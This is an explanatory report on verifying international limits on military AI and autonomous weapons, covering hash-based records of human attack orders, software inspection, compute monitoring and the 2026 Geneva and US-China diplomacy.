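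Knight's checks on customer orders did not help either, because the fault occurred later in the process. The SEC faulted the firm for not comparing the orders leaving its servers with those that had entered. A weapon system could make a similar check by comparing the number of releases with the number of approvals just before firing. If an officer has approved one target and the system is about to release a second missile, it should stop and request confirmation.

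Armed forces that update software often could also miss a machine, as Knight missed a server. If an update fails on one in 1,000 drones, a fleet of 5,000 will have about five running the old version. Before each mission, the force could compare a hash of every drone's software with the hash of the approved version. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation, which amounts to a two-person rule for updates, could have averted Knight's loss.

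### Stopping a machine in a war

A **kill switch** cancels a trading program's outstanding orders and stops it from sending more. Since 2018, European rules have required firms that trade by algorithm to have one. An exchange can also halt trading for everyone. In *Army of None* (2018), the defence analyst Paul Scharre compares autonomous weapons with trading software and warns of a "flash war" in which machines on both sides react to each other faster than people can intervene. He also notes that the comparison is limited, because no authority can halt both sides in a war the way an exchange can halt trading.

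Automatic shutdown is most dangerous in defensive weapons. If a drone that hunts for trucks shuts down after three unexpected weapon releases, the force loses a few hours. If a ship's gun does the same while missiles are arriving, the crew may die. An enemy who knew about the limit could also fire decoys to trigger it. Automatic shutdown therefore suits weapons whose attacks can wait, but for a defensive gun, a loud warning to the operator would be safer.

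Financial regulators can also reconstruct events in more detail than any military watchdog. Under a rule the SEC adopted three weeks before Knight's loss, brokers and exchanges report every order to a central database, including changes, cancellations and trades. If a broker left out an order, the report from the exchange that received it could reveal the omission. Besides comparing strike logs with munitions stocks, a ministry could have the network that carries approvals report separately to the auditor. The auditor would still lack the enemy's records, including its count of the dead.

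## Checking limits on military AI between states

Many people doubt that states can usefully agree to limit military AI, partly because nobody can demand records from two rival armed forces as a stock market regulator can from both sides of a trade. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the US government until 2021, described arms control of AI-enabled weapons as "currently technically unverifiable". Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, quotes that verdict and notes that the commission also wanted the government to look for technical solutions.

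The argument against agreeing limits has four premises:

1. Software is invisible and costs almost nothing to copy, so inspectors cannot find out what AI a state has.
2. Even if inspectors find no autonomous mode in a weapon, its owner can install one after they leave.
3. An inspection thorough enough to be useful would expose military secrets, so no state will allow it.
4. An agreement that nobody can verify is worthless.

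### Software that inspectors cannot see

Mittelsteadt (2021) points out in *AI Verification* that AI software leaves no visible markers, and that machine learning can produce programs even talented engineers cannot decipher. A state could keep a targeting program on a memory stick and copy it to 1,000 drones in a few days.

Weapons are easier to see than software. Altmann, a physicist who has studied disarmament since 1985, thinks a ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles would be the easiest limit to verify, because inspectors could look for guns, bomb bays and under-wing weapon mounts. But about 40 countries already own armed drones, so Altmann accepts that it is too late for such a ban. The ban would also have been hard to apply to the ordinary camera drones that soldiers convert to drop grenades.

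Large weapons programmes are hard to hide. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, argue that a powerful autonomous weapon would need extensive testing in its autonomous mode. An army that wanted 500 drones to hunt tanks together would have to fly them over a test range many times, and satellites or defectors might reveal the flights. But a satellite image would not show whether operators had picked the targets. If a drone can already track a vehicle that its operator has chosen, letting it choose the vehicle itself might take only a small update and little testing. Intelligence agencies would probably miss such an update, even though they have a fair chance of finding a large swarm programme.

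### An autonomous mode installed after the visit

Gubrud and Altmann accept that an owner can add an autonomous mode after an inspection. They wrote their paper for a group of academics who want a ban on autonomous weapons, yet they call it "virtually impossible" to verify that a weapon's software has no autonomous option. They instead propose checking attacks afterwards, under a treaty that requires a person to select each target and order each attack.

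The scheme works like this:

1. The control station records what the operator saw, the commands, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, and the identities of the operator and the commander.
2. When the operator orders an attack, a device at the station calculates a hash of this record and stores it with the time. Gubrud and Altmann call the device a "glass box" because its design is public.
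3. The station sends the hash to a second glass box on the weapon, which separately logs the moment of firing.
4. Inspectors from a treaty organisation collect the hashes from time to time, while the state keeps the records.
5. If somebody later questions an attack, the organisation asks for the record and checks it against the hash.

Suppose a drone fires at 14:02:10. If the station logged the command at 14:02:06 and the drone's glass box holds the same hash, the state can show that the drone was in contact with that station and that the command came before the shot. If the station logged the command at 14:02:15, after the shot, or the drone holds no hash, the state has to explain the discrepancy.

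Altmann's 2024 version lets the treaty organisation investigate randomly chosen attacks as well as suspicious ones. The organisation would wait some months, though probably not much more than a year, until the records were no longer useful to an enemy. Suspicious signs would include reactions too fast for a person, or a swarm that splits into more groups than the available operators could control. Armed forces already record their remote-controlled attacks, so Altmann expects the extra cost to be small.

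Random selection can only catch violations among the attacks for which a state has lodged hashes. Suppose a state lists all 10,000 drone attacks it makes in a year, and 100 of them break the rule. Opening 300 records at random would give the organisation about a 95% chance of picking at least one of the 100. But a state that cheats would probably not lodge hashes for those attacks. The organisation would have to start with evidence from witnesses, satellite images and the enemy's reports, and then ask for the matching records. The accused state might reply that the drone was not its own.

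Jamming is a bigger problem. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* explains that autonomous weapons are attractive partly because they can operate where the signal to the operator is lost, but the glass boxes need that signal. For a drone that destroys itself in the attack, Altmann suggests sending its data to the control station beforehand, which also requires a working link. Negotiators would have to choose between banning attacks by drones that have lost contact, which many armies would refuse, and accepting a target that the operator chose earlier.

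The records, like any log, would show that someone gave a command but not how much thought went into it. Gubrud and Altmann want commanders to have enough information to judge a target without relying on the machine's assessment, but a hash cannot show whether the commanders used that information.

A state could also obey the treaty for years while keeping autonomous software in storage, then install it when a major war began. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann reply that sealed records, routine inspections and national intelligence together would make cheating too risky for "uncertain and hypothetical military benefits". That seems right for a state at peace, but a state that is losing a war may no longer see the benefits as uncertain or hypothetical.

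Altmann says the scheme still needs development and testing, including a systematic study of how states might cheat. Engineers could do much of this in simulations before any government signed a treaty.

### Inspecting a weapon without learning its secrets

An inspector who reads a drone's code might learn how to jam or deceive it. Mittelsteadt proposes opening only the relevant parts to inspection. A drone has separate subsystems for navigation, communications, fuel, firing and so on. The owner would make the firing subsystem a "verification zone", where inspectors may examine the code and wiring. The rest could stay closed as "quarantine zones", which inspectors would assume contain AI.

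The inspectors then trace where the firing subsystem gets its orders. If an order to fire can come from a closed zone, an AI might be sending it, so they cannot verify that a person is in control. If orders can come only from an open zone that leads back to a person, the drone passes. A "verification checkpoint", a small program in front of the firing subsystem, could enforce this rule. For example, it might accept target coordinates from a navigation AI but reject a firing order from the same source. Inspectors could probably read the whole checkpoint, but they could never read all the drone's software.

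Tracing the order back to a person is the hard part, because the drone receives the same radio command whether an officer or a program at the control station sent it. So inspectors would have to examine the station as well, or rely on something like Gubrud and Altmann's video of the operator. Mittelsteadt also acknowledges that many existing weapons are too interconnected to divide up this way, so states might have to wait for new designs.

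Mittelsteadt offers several ways to discourage the owner from changing the software later. Inspectors could keep a hash of the approved code and compare it with a hash of the installed code on their next visit. Engineers could scramble the code to make it harder to alter. A sensor on the weapon could also monitor the faint radiation its electronics give off as they run the program, since an unexpected pattern might mean someone had changed the code.

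The hash comparison would miss the change if a state replaced the software before a battle and restored it before the next visit. The radiation sensor might detect the change, but few armies would go to war with a foreign monitoring device on their drones.

An inspected state could reveal less if inspectors looked for AI chips instead of reading its code. A firing subsystem that has no such chip and no connection to one elsewhere is probably not under AI control. In 2021 Mittelsteadt cited a forecast that 70% of the chips in AI systems would be of a specialised type within five years, which would make them easier to recognise. But small drones may need only an ordinary processor, so the method is least reliable for the cheapest and most numerous weapons. Finding an AI chip in a drone also doesn't prove that AI controls its weapon, because the drone might use the chip to steer around trees.

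In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) warns that solving one verification problem can worsen another. A state that fears spying restricts what monitors can see, which leaves doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use that doubt to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. Better software for analysing the data may not help, because it can also extract secrets from data that looked harmless when the state handed it over. Daley proposes letting the inspected state check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on, so that it does not have to trust them to ignore information unrelated to the agreement.

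How much doubt a government will accept is partly a political choice. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a ban on all nuclear tests, to check whether suspicious tremors were earthquakes or explosions. The United States wanted seven. Daley points out that neither number came from a seismologist. The talks failed, and the treaty that followed did not ban underground tests, the ones that needed inspections.

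### What limits on computing power can reach

The 2025 paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes a detailed scheme for monitoring data centres. The scheme applies to rules on AI that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months. A verifier would have to establish that a state had described its declared computing truthfully and had done no other computing on that scale.

Suppose a state declares a data centre with 10,000 chips and says it spent 90 days, or 900,000 chip-days, training one model there. Inspectors could repeat randomly chosen parts of the training on a small cluster that both sides trust, and check that they get the same results. If the declared training accounts for only 700,000 chip-days, but power readings suggest that the chips were in use the whole time, the state has to explain the other 200,000.

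The paper describes six layers of evidence, each of which could eventually be enough to verify compliance.

| Layer | What it provides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Logs of what each chip did | Unsolved technical problems, and a state may not trust the supplier |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | The strongest versions need new hardware |
| Sensors such as power meters | An estimate of total use, to compare with declared use | Needs trusted computers to repeat some of the work |
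| Whistleblowers | Reports from staff | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Contradictions between staff members' accounts | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Intercepted signals, informants and hacking | Other countries cannot easily check it |

If each layer had an independent 50% chance of catching a violation, all six would miss it less than 2% of the time. In practice the layers would not be fully independent, because a state that built a secret data centre and staffed it with a few loyal officers might defeat several at once. The layers that depend on people could start with little preparation, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* says states could probably get around the technical ones until researchers make substantial progress.

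A state might also want to prove which model produced a given answer without revealing the model. In principle it could use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a statement is true while revealing nothing else, but such proofs need a great deal of computing. Researchers at the University of Waterloo reported in 2024 that their system, zkLLM, took up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. At that rate it could prove 96 runs a day, while a busy chatbot answers millions of questions. Rerunning a random sample of the work takes much less computing, but somebody has to keep the model and the data secure during the rerun.

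AIGI, an AI governance research group at Oxford, is cautiously optimistic about verification in general. It thinks people can already verify some things about AI, but does not expect industry's methods to protect secrets as well as states demand in arms control.

These methods do not cover small models on drones. A company might train software to recognise vehicles using eight chips for five days. That is 40 chip-days, so the data centre in the earlier example could train 22,500 such models in the same 90 days. A limit low enough to cover this company would also cover many universities and small businesses. The six-layer scheme leaves out small projects to avoid intruding on them. Once the software is on the drone, it no longer needs a data centre.

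A large model that helps to choose targets is easier for inspectors to reach, because it probably runs in a data centre. But inspectors who verify how a state trained the model do not learn what the state's officers later ask it to do. Limits on training also go out of date. Daley notes that engineers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power, and that a model can gain abilities without new training when it uses more computing power on each answer.

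### Whether an unverified agreement is worthless

States regularly respect some weapons bans that have no compliance measures. Gubrud and Altmann list the bans on dumdum bullets, which expand inside the body, on weapons whose fragments do not show up on X-rays, and on lasers designed to blind.

As with landmines, however, an army would gain little by cheating. Autonomous weapons are more tempting because they can keep working under jamming, make up for a shortage of soldiers and be replaced cheaply. A ban on them would therefore need more verification.

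An agreement to limit military AI would not need perfect verification. Mittelsteadt borrows a test from Paul Nitze, a former US deputy defence secretary, who wanted verification to detect any militarily significant violation in time to deny the other side its benefit. Checks that fail this test can still discourage cheating if a state is unsure whether they will expose it. Early nuclear safeguards repeatedly missed undeclared facilities, but *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) notes that those weapons programmes were all discovered or ended before they produced a weapon. AI allows less time to detect violations, because an army could load new software onto its drones in days, while a secret nuclear bomb takes years to build.

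Altmann adds that governments have sometimes called a treaty unverifiable when they opposed it for other reasons. The technical objections still have merit, though they are much stronger against some limits than others. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, conclude that a total ban on military AI is unworkable, but that states could prohibit some uses if the prohibitions are clear and compliance is verifiable.

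The argument that limits on military AI are impossible to verify largely holds for a rule about what software a small drone may contain. It is weaker for a rule that a person must order each attack, because inspectors could check some attacks afterwards. It is weaker still for limits on very large training runs, which need buildings, electricity and thousands of chips.

### Confidence-building measures and the Political Declaration

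States that cannot agree on limits can still share information. Fujimoto and Benz describe confidence-building measures as steps that reduce risk through transparency and cooperation rather than agreed limits. They think it may be too early for AI arms control, since countries are still working out their own policies, but they think states could start with these measures.

A 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on incidents at sea set rules for avoiding dangerous manoeuvres, without limiting either navy. Officers from both sides met every year to discuss incidents. States could draw up similar rules for uncrewed ships and aircraft, for example on how close they may approach another country's vessels.

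Altmann suggests trying out the sealed records in the same way. A trusted intermediary would hold the hashes, and if a state chose to release a recording of an attack, the intermediary could confirm that nobody had altered it. A state that expected false accusations would have a good reason to join. A guilty state could keep its recording secret, so the scheme would be more useful for clearing innocent states than for exposing violations.

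The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. Under the declaration, states should review the legality of their systems, have senior officials oversee the riskiest uses, train operators, test systems throughout their working lives, and make sure people can switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. An early version included human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the version that states endorsed did not.

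The declaration is not legally binding, and neither China nor Russia had endorsed it by November 2024. It calls for auditable methods and documentation but leaves each state to audit itself. No state has to report on what it has done, accept inspectors or answer a complaint from another. The declaration is probably most useful for helping willing governments write better rules of their own.

### The Geneva talks

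States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Decisions require consensus, so any of the 128 parties can block them. In 2023 the parties told a group of experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding what kind of instrument. The group's Dutch chair produced a draft known as the rolling text. In September 2025, 42 countries said the draft was a good enough basis for negotiations, and more than 70 had said so by September 2026, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

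As of May 2025, the rolling text relied on measures that each state would take itself, such as legal reviews and training. It did not provide for international inspections.

The CCW's Review Conference met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what to do next. A clear majority initially backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, according to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. In *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots published a count of the states in favour of binding rules or open to them. The legal news site Jurist reports the main positions:

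- Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. Its supporters argued that the existing laws of war were not designed for automated targeting.
- The United States preferred voluntary norms.
- Russia argued that existing law already governs autonomous weapons and that the talks must also take account of states' defence interests.

Supporters of a treaty spent the final night weakening their text to win over Russia and the United States. Under the draft at about 2 a.m. on Saturday 21 November, states would "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 the draft used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

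The expert group will work on an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this "a significant step forward" (quoted in Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate binding rules. The new mandate is a small advance, since the experts may now draft a whole instrument instead of elements for one. But the United States and Russia can each still prevent the instrument from becoming binding.

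Neither Løvold nor Jurist mentions any proposal for checking compliance. Altmann had remarked in 2024 that verification played a surprisingly small part in this debate. The objections Jurist reports were about whether new law is needed, so a working glass box would probably not have changed Russia's position.

Løvold concludes that states serious about protecting people from AI weapons will have to pursue rules outside the Geneva talks, where the United States and Russia resisted a treaty. They could write one without those two countries, as other states did with landmines, and include sealed records or inspections from the start. The treaty would not bind the United States or Russia, but its members could show whether the checks worked.

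### Promises between Washington and Beijing

In November 2024 President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They announced no way to check this, and neither country is likely to let the other inspect its launch system. The promise may hold anyway, because neither government has much to gain from letting a machine start a nuclear war. It would be hardest to keep if either government feared that a surprise attack could kill its leaders before they responded, because automatic retaliation would then look more attractive.

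Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. They met again in Shenzhen in November and reached an understanding on military AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the understanding in a television interview the next day, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

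Bessent described the understanding between Trump and Xi in two ways. One was that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, which would cover every drone strike. The other was that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", which would let a general order an offensive and leave thousands of drones to choose their own targets. Both require only that a human be "involved", which is less than being in control. A week later, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

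None of these texts and promises gives one state a way to check another.

| Agreement or text | Legal force | Means of checking another state |
|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Not binding | None |
| Biden-Xi statement, 2024 | Political promise | None |
| CCW rolling text, May 2025 | Draft | None; states review their own weapons |
| CCW mandate, November 2026 | Force of the future instrument undecided | None reported; the experts could propose some by 2028 |
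| Trump-Xi understanding, November 2026 | Political promise | None announced |

The US-China channel might be the quickest place to add a check on human control, if the two governments let it cover military incidents. Suppose an American drone fires on a Chinese patrol boat and Beijing suspects that no person gave the order. Washington could release the operator's record, and Beijing could check it against a hash that a neutral country had held since the day of the incident. The two governments would have to agree in advance on what to record and who would hold the hashes, but neither would have to admit an inspector.
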